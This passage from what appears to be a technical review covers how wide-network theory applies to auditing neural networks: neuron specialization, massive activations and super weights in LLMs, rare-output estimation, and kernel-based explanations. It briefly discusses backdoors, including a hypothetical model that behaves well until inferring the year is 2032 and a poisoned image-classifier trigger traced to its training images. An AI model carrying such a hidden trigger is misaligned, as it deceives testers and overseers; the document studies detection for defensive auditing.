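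The second mechanism has the lower energy as long as N₁ is below √(N₂d). For N₂ = 10,000 and d = 100, the switch happens at about N₁ = 1,000, ignoring constants. The feature should appear in the first hidden layer below this width and in the second above it. Rubin and colleagues observed this switch in experiments. As they widened the first layer, its number of specialized neurons at first grew roughly as N₁^(1/3), as predicted. Then neurons in the second layer specialized instead, and the first layer approached the random pattern.

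When all the widths grow in proportion to d, both mechanisms need a number of examples proportional to d. Two networks of different widths could therefore learn equally well from similar amounts of data but store the feature in different layers. An auditor who finds a feature in one layer of a narrow model may find it in a different layer of a wider one.

The method is heuristic and predicts how quantities scale rather than their exact values. Rubin and colleagues point out that the bound on the number of examples can become useless when networks overfit, for instance with very weak regularization. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't yet cover superposition, where several features share the same neurons.

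### When width grows with the input dimension

The theories so far concern targets with a few features, but in a realistic network the number of useful features may be comparable to the number of neurons. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies an extreme case, in which a two-layer student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network of the same size. The width grows in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of training examples grows in proportion to d², so the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights.

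With few examples, the student learns combinations of the teacher's weights, but none of its neurons needs to match any particular teacher neuron. A small example with squared activations shows how this is possible. Two neurons with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) compute x₁² + x₂². Two neurons that point along the diagonals compute

(x₁ + x₂)²/2 + (x₁ − x₂)²/2,

which is also x₁² + x₂². The function is the same, although no neuron in one network resembles a neuron in the other. Cubic and higher terms would distinguish the two networks, but they take more data to learn.

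As the number of examples grows, student neurons begin to specialize, aligning with individual teacher neurons. The student first learns the teacher neurons with the largest output weights, because they influence the labels most. If the teacher's output weights take many different values, specialization happens in a sequence of transitions. If they are all equal, almost all neurons specialize together. An auditor therefore can't conclude from good predictions that individual neurons have a meaning. Before the transition, each teacher feature is spread across the layer, so looking for a single neuron that computes it would be a mistake.

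This regime is also difficult for theories that consider one neuron at a time against a fixed background, as the test with 2,048 separately trained neurons does. Barbier and colleagues' formula contains a quantity that depends on the whole weight matrix, so they don't expect a single-neuron calculation to be exact.

### From posterior sampling to ordinary training

Nearly all these results describe networks after noisy training has reached its stable distribution, and getting there can take extremely long. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel ran 360,000 passes through the data for their main comparison. Practical training is much shorter and usually has no deliberately added noise, so it is unclear which of these results apply to it.

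The theory's predictions about which kinds of neuron appear seem to hold best in trained networks. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky report that training without noise also leads to sparse or redundant codes. They think the important ingredient is weight decay on the output weights that becomes stronger as the dataset grows. Developers don't commonly use this, which may explain why others had not noticed these codes. For modular addition, *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) analyses two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. It describes a move from the kernel regime to feature learning as the most promising explanation of grokking. This agrees with the sampling theory on the broad mechanism, but it doesn't imply that the transition occurs at the noise level or dataset size that the sampling theory predicts.

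The timing of specialization is much less likely to carry over. Barbier and colleagues tried several algorithms on their task, and for some targets one sampling method got stuck before it reached the specialized solution. Adam, a standard training algorithm, may need time exponential in the input dimension to find it, though the evidence isn't conclusive for every kind of target. In such a case, the theory can be correct that almost all networks in the posterior are specialized, even though none of the networks people train are specialized.

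Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, calculate the timing for ordinary stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. The teacher and student again have the same width, proportional to the input dimension d, but all output weights are fixed and equal. Early in training, the student learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target. At this stage, the overlaps between individual student and teacher neurons stay near the size expected by chance, about 1/√d, and follow a normal distribution, so a few averages can describe the whole network.

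This simple description fails when neurons begin to specialize, after a number of steps of order

N^r / (log N)^(r−2).

The exponent r is the lowest degree above two that appears when the activation function is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials (constant, linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts). It is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU, which has no cubic part. For N = 100, the formula gives about 220,000 steps for tanh and 4.7 million for ReLU, leaving out constants. The best possible learner needs a number of examples of order d², which is 10,000 when d = 100. An ordinary training run could therefore have more than enough data for specialization in principle and still end long before it happens.

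Zhou and colleagues found no similarly small set of equations for the period after specialization begins, but they can predict when it starts, which features the activation function favours, and how neurons improve once each is matched to a teacher neuron. Their results assume very small learning rates and unstructured random inputs, and real data could make specialization faster or slower.

Before applying a posterior-sampling theory to a trained network, an auditor should test whether training has come close to the stable distribution. One way is to start several runs from very different weights, including some in which a few neurons are already specialized, and see whether they all end up with the same mix of neurons. Checking that the neurons have stopped changing isn't enough, because they also stop changing when a network is stuck. If the specialized starts remain specialized and the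 random starts don't become specialized, the outcome depends on the training history, and the theory can't be used to determine which outcome describes the network under audit.

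## Individually important neurons and weights in large language models

The bound on the effect of removing one neuron holds only if no neuron's term is exceptionally large. Trained language models can badly violate this condition. In Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, setting one particular weight to zero makes the model produce gibberish instead of fluent text. Whether an infinite-width limit can still describe such a model depends on what happens to these exceptional neurons and weights as the model gets wider, and on whether they affect the behaviour an auditor asks about.

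A language model keeps a running vector for each token it reads. The vector has several thousand coordinates, called channels, and their number d is the model's width. In each layer, an attention block first adds information from other tokens to the vector. A feedforward block, which has one hidden layer of neurons, then processes each token separately and adds its output to that token's vector. Before each block, a normalization step rescales the vector, typically to length √d. An individually important component can be a channel, a hidden neuron or a single weight.

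### The findings up to 2024

In 2022, Tim Dettmers and co-workers described outlier features, which are channels with large values at many tokens. Their criterion requires values above 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and found 10 such channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. The models have widths of 4,096 and 5,120, so these are less than half a percent of the channels in each.

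The paper mainly studies massive activations, which are much rarer. A massive activation is the value of one channel at one token that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 activations were massive. They were always in the same two channels, neither of which was an outlier feature, and they occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

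When Sun, Chen and colleagues set these four massive activations to zero, accuracy on multiple-choice tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, rose from 5.47 to infinity. Performance did not suffer when they zeroed four ordinary activations instead, or when they replaced the massive ones with their averages over other texts. The model depends on the massive activations, but they act as constants and carry almost no information about the particular text.

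*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced massive activations back to single weights. The super weight of Llama-7B connects one hidden neuron in an early feedforward block to one channel. Removing it cut average accuracy from 70% to 35% and raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing the 7,000 largest other weights left accuracy at 69% and perplexity at 6.08. Without the super weight, the massive activation shrank by 75%. Restoring the activation by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

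The models that Yu and colleagues list have between one and six super weights. The Llama model with 7 billion parameters has one, the 13-billion model has two and the 30-billion model has three, but Phi-3-mini has six with only 3.8 billion parameters.

### Newer models

Later work found that some models survive the loss of their massive activations. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zeroing test on a wide range of models. These are some of the perplexities they measured on Wikipedia text:

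| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |

OLMo-7B collapsed too, but its successor OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations at all. In every model that had them, replacing them with their averages made almost no difference. In Gemma-3, the damage was small at 1 billion weights, large at 4 billion and small at 12 billion, so model size alone doesn't predict it, and Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator that does.

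The newer evidence on super weights is less conclusive. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose to at least 3,500 in all five. In five other models, they removed the two largest feedforward weights, and this had no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but size is a poor way to find super weights, since the one in Llama-7B isn't the largest weight. Two of the unaffected models, LLaMA-3.2-1B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, collapse when their massive activations are set to zero, so the search by size missed whatever produces those activations.

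The damage also depends on the metric. Removing OLMo-7B's super weights multiplied its perplexity by 4,400 but reduced its accuracy on a set of easy science questions only from 73% to 61%. Anyone who tested only multiple-choice answers would badly underestimate the importance of these weights.

Mixture-of-experts models contain subnetworks called experts, and *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* finds that a very small number of them are pivotal. In a small test reported in the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) found candidate super weights in every mixture-of-experts model examined, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text without them. Wesel suggests that spreading tokens evenly over the experts usually keeps any one weight from becoming indispensable, but hasn't tested this.

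### How a channel gets so large

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out the mechanism in Llama and Qwen models. Each hidden neuron in their feedforward blocks multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In one or two early blocks, a few neurons compute nearly proportional sums, so their product is close to a square. The block's output in an affected channel is then approximately

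g (s·h)²,

where h is the normalized vector, s is a fixed direction of length 1 and g is a constant. Since h has length √d, the output is g d c², where c is the cosine of the angle between h and s. A token aligned with s gets gd. For a token pointing in a random direction, c² is about 1/d and the output is about g. With d = 4,096, the aligned token's output is thus about 4,096 times as large.

The affected channels share almost the same direction s, which is why they become large together. The first token nearly always aligns with s. It can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the Llama and Qwen models tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) find in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single input channel of the block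 controls the effect, and that its position is fixed for each model.

If g and the alignment stayed the same as the model widened, the ratio between massive and ordinary outputs would grow in proportion to d. But training may change g, so the formula allows an outlier at any width without predicting one.

Normalization limits the effect of this growth. Suppose one of 4,096 channels has value M and all others have value 1. After normalization, the large channel has a value of 54 for M = 100, 63.9 for M = 1,000 and 64.0 for M = 10,000. It can never exceed √4,096 = 64, so later blocks receive almost the same input whether the raw value is 1,000 or 10,000. The other channels shrink to 0.06 at M = 1,000, which almost erases the token's own content and makes all tokens with massive activations nearly identical as inputs to the next block.

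A normalized value near √d has the same scaling as the outlier neurons in small ReLU classifiers. A channel with such a value accounts for nearly all of the vector's squared length, however wide the model is. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) measured this share in Pythia-410m, which has 1,024 channels. At the token with the largest activations, the top three channels accounted for 55% of the squared length about a tenth of the way through training and 99% at the end.

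### Attention sinks and normalization

One proposed cause of massive activations is the attention mechanism. The attention weights of each head must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Heads often put the surplus on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. A massive activation makes this token easy to single out and turns its contribution into a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues supported this explanation by giving each head of a small GPT-2 model an extra learned slot for surplus attention. The model performed equally well and developed no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found that the same remedy fails in some other models.

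The layer where massive activations appear, relative to the attention sink, also varies between models. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 7 billion weights, changing one setting at a time, and showed that attention sinks can exist without massive activations. The sink ratio measures how common these sinks are.

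| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each channel | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 34% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63% | 1,848 |
| Heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4% | 291 |

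In the first five rows, the largest activation varies 80-fold while perplexity stays between 9.5 and 10.4. This is strong evidence that normalization controls the size of massive activations, and that a model doesn't need them if it is trained without them from the start.

By contrast, *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that replacing normalization with a bounded function made training less stable and the final model worse, and that clipping the outliers sometimes made training diverge. But the model performed no worse when a learned vector just before normalization supplied the large values instead. On this account, the model needs a way to rescale its other channels. A huge number in the running vector can provide this, but so can learned gates on the attention output. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the largest activation in a Qwen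 model with about a billion weights was 17,536 without gates and 378 with them.

### Optimizer and weight decay

Normalization doesn't explain why the large values sit in single channels. The architecture treats rotated versions of the running vector almost equally, so the same large component could be spread over all channels. McClendon and colleagues cite earlier work in which Nelson Elhage and co-workers attributed the pattern to Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight and so treats individual channels as special. They also cite a model with 1.4 billion weights that Jungwoo Park and co-workers trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer, and which did not develop the usual outliers.

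Their own measurements support this account. In Pythia, the raw gradients that maintain the large channels are about 100 times too weak to offset weight decay, but they are strong enough after Adam rescales them. In a model with 51 million weights, the peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay.

The effect of width therefore depends on the training recipe. Independent weight decay, for instance, raises λ in proportion to width. If the square-root rule holds for large models, this change alone would make the massive activation a quarter as large in a model 16 times as wide. An experimenter who kept λ constant would see no such reduction and could reach a different conclusion about width.

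Chance determines which channels become large. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds and found no overlap among the models' top three channels. A theory could therefore predict the number and size of the large channels but not their positions.

### What a limit could include

A limit that treats a few outliers separately from the bulk, like van Meegen and Sompolinsky's, could describe massive activations if their number stayed small and their share of the vector's squared length approached a constant as d grew. Replacing these activations with their averages doesn't hurt perplexity, so the units treated separately could be constants in a theory of perplexity. Whether the share approaches a constant could be tested by training the same model at several widths. If the share stays near 99%, the limit has to treat the massive activations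 separately. If it falls as 1/d, their contribution vanishes and an ordinary average over channels becomes accurate. Measuring the activations' raw size isn't enough, because it can grow while the share stays the same.

The answer also depends on which width goes to infinity. Chizat's limit for residual networks averages over hidden neurons but not over channels, so it can accommodate a large channel. But a super weight belongs to one hidden neuron among thousands, and if its effect stays the same as neurons are added, an average over neurons can't represent it. Under μP, the number of channels also grows, and the theory must treat both kinds of outlier explicitly.

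Some outliers depend on parts of training that a theory leaves out. Researchers can find these outliers by holding the width fixed and changing the optimizer, weight decay or normalization one at a time, as in the table above. Gibson and Reisinger's limit for transformers omits normalization and feedforward neurons, so it can't contain the mechanism that produces massive activations, though a more complete limit might.

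A large activation may also have little effect on the behaviour in question. Size says nothing about this, so an auditor has to set the activation to zero and measure the change. In Gemma-3-12B, perplexity changes by about 0.5%, and a theory of average loss can ignore the outlier. Two precautions are necessary:

- Outliers can substitute for one another. Partway through the training of Pythia-410m, removing one of the three large channels reduced attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing all three reduced it by 0.08. The auditor should therefore remove them together.
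- An activation that hardly affects perplexity may affect something else. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that massive activations rise during pretraining together with the model's accuracy under adversarial changes to its token embeddings. This is a correlation, but it is reason enough to repeat the removal test on adversarial inputs.

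### Neurons with a dedicated function

Massive activations play a role in processing almost every text, but an auditor may care more about neurons that hold one piece of knowledge or carry out one task. Subramanian and colleagues report that Yihong Liu and co-workers (2025) found groups of neurons specific to a relation between facts. The knowledge is spread over many neurons, some neurons are involved in several relations, and switching off the neurons for one relation can damage others. This result about groups doesn't show that any single neuron is indispensable. Whether an infinite-width limit could include such a group depends on whether the group keeps a fixed share of the layer as the model widens or only a fixed number of neurons.

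### Many circuits in one wide network

Dmitry Vaintrob, who proved the theorem on width-robust learnability with Kaarel Hänni, conjectured in 2026 that a large language model consists of many small circuits, each simple enough that the model's width is effectively infinite for it. Infinite-width theory could then apply to language models even though language as a whole is far too complex for it. The circuits would be mostly independent but share resources, mainly weight norm (the total size of the weights). Because they compete for these resources, each circuit would behave as if it had been trained with much stronger weight decay. Under standard scaling, a single task would leave the neurons almost frozen, but many tasks together could put each circuit in the mean-field regime.

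A simplified version, in which the circuits divide up the neurons instead of the weight norm, shows how this could happen. In the two-layer network with γ = 1/2 and N = 4,096, each term needs to shift by only 1/64 if all neurons are used for one task, but by 1 if they are split into 64 circuits of 64 neurons. Dividing a circuit's sum by √4,096 = 64 is the same as averaging over its 64 neurons, which is the mean-field scaling.

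Each circuit has an effective width of 64 instead of 4,096, so removing one neuron changes the circuit's output by about 1/64. With 1,024 circuits, each would have only four neurons, and no infinite-width theory would apply. If wider models learn proportionally more circuits, the number of neurons per circuit does not grow. Circuits could avoid this problem by sharing neurons, but they would then interfere with one another.

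Vaintrob argues mainly from theory and small networks. He cites the theorem and the example of modular addition, where narrow and infinitely wide networks find the same kind of solution. He also mentions a model of sparse denoising in which the effect of shared resources can be calculated. He hopes that some mechanisms in language models, such as induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, will turn out to work the same way.

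He doesn't expect this to be a complete theory. His most relevant reservation is that a circuit may come to depend on one neuron or a small group with no redundancy, which breaks the method's basic assumption. He thinks there is much evidence that this happens in some circuits, especially in vision models, and that these circuits would need a separate analysis. The theorem assumes a bounded activation function partly to exclude such neurons. The feedforward blocks of Llama models, where massive activations arise, multiply two sums and have no such bound.

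Super weights count against the claim that circuits are mostly independent, since one weight can disable nearly all of them at once. They don't refute it outright, because a constant that every circuit uses could be added to the theory. A better test would use a simple task that models of several widths can all do, such as adding days of the week:

- If the conjecture is right, the largest effect of removing one neuron on this task should shrink as the model widens. If it stays the same, the conjecture is false for that circuit.
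- Adding unrelated tasks to the training data should change the circuit in the same way as stronger weight decay. If it doesn't, the circuits aren't competing for weight norm as Vaintrob supposes.

### Why comparing released models isn't enough

Nobody seems to have run either test on language models, and comparisons between released models can't replace them. McClendon and colleagues found that the largest channel stands out more from the median in larger Pythia models. But these models are wider, deeper and have more attention heads, and any of these differences could be responsible. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) tries to predict how massive activations develop from depth, width and number of heads. Even good predictions would not show the effect of width alone if all three increase together.

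Some measures look independent of model size because of how researchers define them. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) count 328 influential features in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They define influential features as the top 2% of 16,384, so the count would be 328 for any model. Their finding that influence is distributed similarly in the two models is more informative, but it covers only two sizes and is not about individual neurons.

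Another comparison by Sun, Canziani and colleagues comes closest to a controlled experiment. With everything else fixed, increasing the number of heads from 8 to 32 raised the largest activation from 1,253 to 3,818. Adding heads widens the attention blocks but leaves the number of channels unchanged. Settling the question would require varying the number of channels and the number of feedforward neurons separately, with the same depth, head dimension and training text. Each width would need several random seeds, because the number of large channels varied between one and three across seeds. Weight decay needs particular care because keeping it constant and scaling it with width are both reasonable and may give different limits.

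An auditor who has only one model can still reject an explanation. If removing one weight changes the output by more than the tolerance, a theory that requires every weight's effect to be smaller than the tolerance is wrong about this model, regardless of how wider models behave.

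## Tools that apply wide-network theory to a given network

Researchers have used wide-network theory to build tools that estimate a network's average output from its weights, explain its predictions in terms of training examples, search for learned features, and certify its predictions against tampered training data. An auditor has to check whether each tool's results apply to a trained network of ordinary width or only to a random or infinitely wide one.

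### Averaging over inputs instead of random starts

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, wants to estimate how often a network does something catastrophic, even when the event is too rare to appear in tests. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a first step, a method for estimating the average output of a single multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain feedforward network) over normally distributed random inputs. The network's weights are random, but the method is given their values.

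The Gaussian-process theory of wide networks answers a different question. It fixes the input and averages over random starts, so it predicts an average output of zero for every input. One particular network usually has a nonzero average over inputs, which depends on its weights. For a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, we can calculate it exactly. If the input x is standard normal, then wᵢ·x is normal with a standard deviation equal to the length of wᵢ, and its ReLU averages about 0.40 times that length. With γ = 1/2, the network's average output is therefore

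(0.40/√N) Σ aᵢ|wᵢ|,

which we can read off the weights without running the network. In deeper networks, the inputs to later neurons are only approximately normal, so the calculation needs corrections.

The usual alternative is to run the network on M random inputs and average the results. The squared error then falls as 1/M, and each run takes about N² multiplications per layer.

### Carrying cumulants through the layers

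Wu and colleagues describe each layer's activations by their cumulants, a series of numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure skewness, including joint skewness across several neurons. All cumulants from the third order up are zero for a normal distribution, and in a wide random network they are small. The method, called cumulant propagation, works as follows:

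1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
2. Apply the weights. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of activations, so its cumulants are weighted sums of the cumulants in the layer below.
3. Apply the activation function. Written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, it gives the activations' cumulants as an infinite series, of which the method keeps the largest terms.
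4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer. The averages at the output are the estimate.

Suppose a ReLU neuron's input has mean 0.5 and variance 1. If the input is exactly normal, the average activation is 0.698. A third cumulant of 0.1 lowers this to 0.695.

Choosing which terms to drop takes some care. If two ReLU neurons have standard normal inputs with covariance c, the covariance of their activations is

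0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.0066c⁴ + …

At N = 256, the covariance c between different neurons is typically about 1/√256, or 1/16, so dropping the series terms after c² changes the result by less than one part in 100,000. The variance of a single neuron's activation follows from the same series with c = 1, and there dropping those terms causes an error of about 3% at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. When the highest order K is odd, they also track one number from the next order. Without these two adjustments, the squared error no longer fell as the network widened.

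With them, it falls as N^(−K). Higher orders take more computation. At N = 256, the third-order cumulants alone form a table of 16.8 million entries. From the third order on, storing the highest-order table more compactly cuts the running time by another factor of N. To reach a squared error of ε², the resulting method takes time of order N/ε², compared with N²/ε² for sampling.

Wu and colleagues prove this saving for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, averaged over random weights. The result also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/N², so the method is useful when one needs a precise answer.

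### Tests with 256 neurons per layer

The experiments used ReLU networks and compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion random inputs. At a width of 256, the results depended strongly on depth:

| Hidden layers | Efficiency of the best versions compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times as efficient |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times, and in some cases more |
| 8 | Less efficient once K reaches 4 |

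With four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error is at most a constant times (L/N)^K, where L is the depth, N is the width, and the constant depends on K. This bound would explain why the method is less accurate in deeper networks. The same ratio of depth to width governs the corrections for randomly initialized networks. According to the theorem, the method would also beat sampling with eight layers if the network were wide enough.

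These figures count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the method often loses to sampling because nobody has optimized the code for the hardware.

### Rare outputs

Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a neuron's input exceeds 3 by replacing the last ReLU with a function that equals 1 if the input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then this probability.

A standard normal variable exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. A third cumulant of 0.1 raises this to about 0.194%, a 44% increase. In the earlier example, the same cumulant changed the average activation by only 0.4%.

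In the test, cumulant propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 samples on a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, counting the threshold layer. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than 1/5,695. In about 99 of 100 attempts, 5,695 samples contain no event that rare, so sampling gives an estimate of zero. In the remaining attempt, the estimate is 100 times too high. Cumulant propagation outperformed all the alternatives tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695, or about one in 57 million.

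An expansion around a normal distribution can predict rare outputs, the hardest observable on the ladder, when the weights are random and the inputs are normal. Earlier experiments on trained networks were less encouraging. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on small transformers with one to four layers. The rare event was that a randomly chosen token received the highest score, which had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

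Fitting a normal distribution to the scores worked badly because their tails did not follow the shape of the rest. A better method split the final activations into two parts and recombined parts from different samples, treating the parts as independent. Importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects the estimate for that bias, worked best.

Importance sampling works only if one can find such inputs. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write documents that trigger this inference, but its weights would still contain the branch that responds to the date. This is the main argument for methods that analyze the weights, even though they did worse in these tests.

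### From random to trained weights

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the work on cumulant propagation, says that the method relies on random weights. Training can make specific higher-order deviations much more important than in a random network.

For example, suppose four neurons carry the signs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄, each 1 or −1 at random, and a fifth carries their product, or parity. Any four of these five neurons are independent of one another, so all their joint cumulants up to the fourth order are zero, but the joint cumulant of all five is 1. A calculation that stops at the fourth order would therefore treat the fifth neuron as unrelated to the others. Tracking every fifth-order cumulant in a layer of 256 neurons would take a table of about 10¹² entries, of which only this one and its rearrangements matter.

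Outlier neurons cause a different problem because one very large activation can supply most of a neuron's input. That input is then no longer a sum of many small terms, so there is no reason to expect it to be nearly normally distributed.

Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a student network of width 8, adjusting it to reduce its estimated difference from a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate as the student's weights stopped being random.

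The Alignment Research Center proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order deviations to track. An algorithm would update this advice after each gradient step, so that the advice grows with the structure that training creates. In the parity example, the advice would identify the one relevant fifth-order cumulant. The advice might be a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. The distribution would contain what the network has learned, and the estimator could treat everything else as random.

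No such algorithm exists yet, and the proposal faces several difficulties:

- Wu and colleagues think the estimator will probably need access to the training history. An auditor who receives only the finished weights couldn't construct the advice, so the developer would have to do it during training.
- A structured distribution over the weights may miss what matters. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to invert. If a network begins by applying such a function to its own weights, the relevant structure may be in the result, while the weights themselves still look random. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the idea doesn't quite work as stated for this reason.
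- Cumulant propagation starts from a formula for the input distribution. For photographs or text, we have only examples.

### Explaining predictions with the network's own kernel

Other tools start from the trained weights. One is the empirical NTK, which is the NTK computed at the network's current weights. The infinite-width NTK depends only on the architecture and the distribution of starting weights, so two networks that match in both have the same infinite-width NTK even if one learned to recognize dogs and the other to read digits, while their empirical NTKs differ after training.

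If the kernel changed during training, regression with the final kernel is only a surrogate, a simpler model that may or may not behave like the network. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested how well such surrogates work for classifiers. For each class c, the surrogate's score is

score_c(x) = b_c + Σ W_ci κ(x, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples and κ is a similarity computed from the empirical NTK. They fitted the numbers W_ci and b_c to the training labels. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one training example, which is what makes the surrogate an explanation.

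Their main measure of fidelity is Kendall's τ, which compares how the network and the surrogate rank test inputs by their confidence in the correct class. It is the share of input pairs that both models put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across eight combinations of architecture and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. The combinations included image classifiers and the language model BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

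The results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 show why accuracy alone is a poor test. The last column shows how often both models assign an image to the same wrong class.

| Kernel | Accuracy compared with the network | Kendall's τ | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | −0.30 points | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Trace NTK, compressed | −0.20 points | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Pseudo-NTK, compressed | −0.30 points | 0.41 | 0.71 |
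| Final-layer activations | −0.20 points | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The trace NTK adds up the kernels for the separate classes, while the pseudo-NTK adds up the network's outputs before taking gradients. Both surrogates are 0.30 points less accurate than the network, but one's ranking of inputs is much closer to the network's than the other's is. Compressing each gradient into 10,240 random combinations of its entries reduced the computing time for the trace NTK from 389 hours to about one.

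Even at a τ of 0.78, the surrogate puts 11% of pairs in the wrong order, and a high τ doesn't guarantee agreement on any particular input. Some agreement would also arise without any shared mechanism, because the same images tend to be difficult for different accurate classifiers. Measuring τ between two networks trained from different random initializations would show how much agreement arises this way.

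Fidelity was lower when the training data contained a backdoor. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the training images and relabeled them as a target class, so the network learned to assign that class to any image with the square. For the trace NTK, τ was 0.64 on clean test images and 0.57 on images with the square, and the measure of shared mistakes was 0.44 and 0.12, respectively.

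Yet the same kernel was very good at tracing the backdoor to the poisoned training images. The researchers flagged a test image if at least three of the five training images most similar to it were poisoned. This caught every poisoned test image with almost no false alarms. With the kernel of final-layer activations, only 1.65% of the flagged images were poisoned. A kernel can therefore help with one audit question even when its surrogate is a mediocre model of the network, although the trigger here, a fixed yellow square, is fairly easy to trace.

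In these explanations, no small group of training images dominated a prediction, so showing an auditor the five most influential images could be misleading. Engel and colleagues think this even spread of influence results from a step that gives every input a similarity of 1 with itself, so the spread may reflect the tool more than the network.

### Looking for features in the kernel

The empirical NTK may also reveal which features a network has learned. For a given set of inputs, each eigenvector of the kernel assigns one number to every input, just as a feature such as "the next word is a noun" does. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match known features.

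One test used a two-layer network of 512 neurons that had learned modular addition with p = 29. Its kernel had two distinct blocks of 56 large eigenvalues. The first block matched waves in the two input numbers n and m separately, and the second matched waves in n + m and n − m. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the second block scored 26.5 for the waves in n + m, compared with 1.8 for random vectors.

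Only the second block reflects learning. The first existed before training because it follows from the architecture and the symmetry of the task. The match with the waves in n + m grew during training, fastest around when the network began to generalize. An auditor who looked only at the final kernel might attribute both blocks to training.

A one-layer transformer gave a stricter test. It learns only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed and so can't be predicted from the architecture alone. In one run, the network used two frequencies, and the top five eigenvectors of the output layer's kernel scored 3.97 out of 4 for the waves in n + m at those frequencies.

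Lin then applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, using 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. Lin looked for 14 grammatical features, such as whether the model's predicted next word was a verb or was plural. In each of the 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors, chose the best match for each feature on half of the passages, and scored that match on the other half. The score is the probability that a random passage with the feature ranks above a random passage without it.

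The eigenvectors scored higher than principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main directions in a network's activations, on all 14 features except third person. They scored 0.994 for nouns and 0.80 for plurals, compared with 0.964 and 0.72 for principal component analysis. Both methods scored well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

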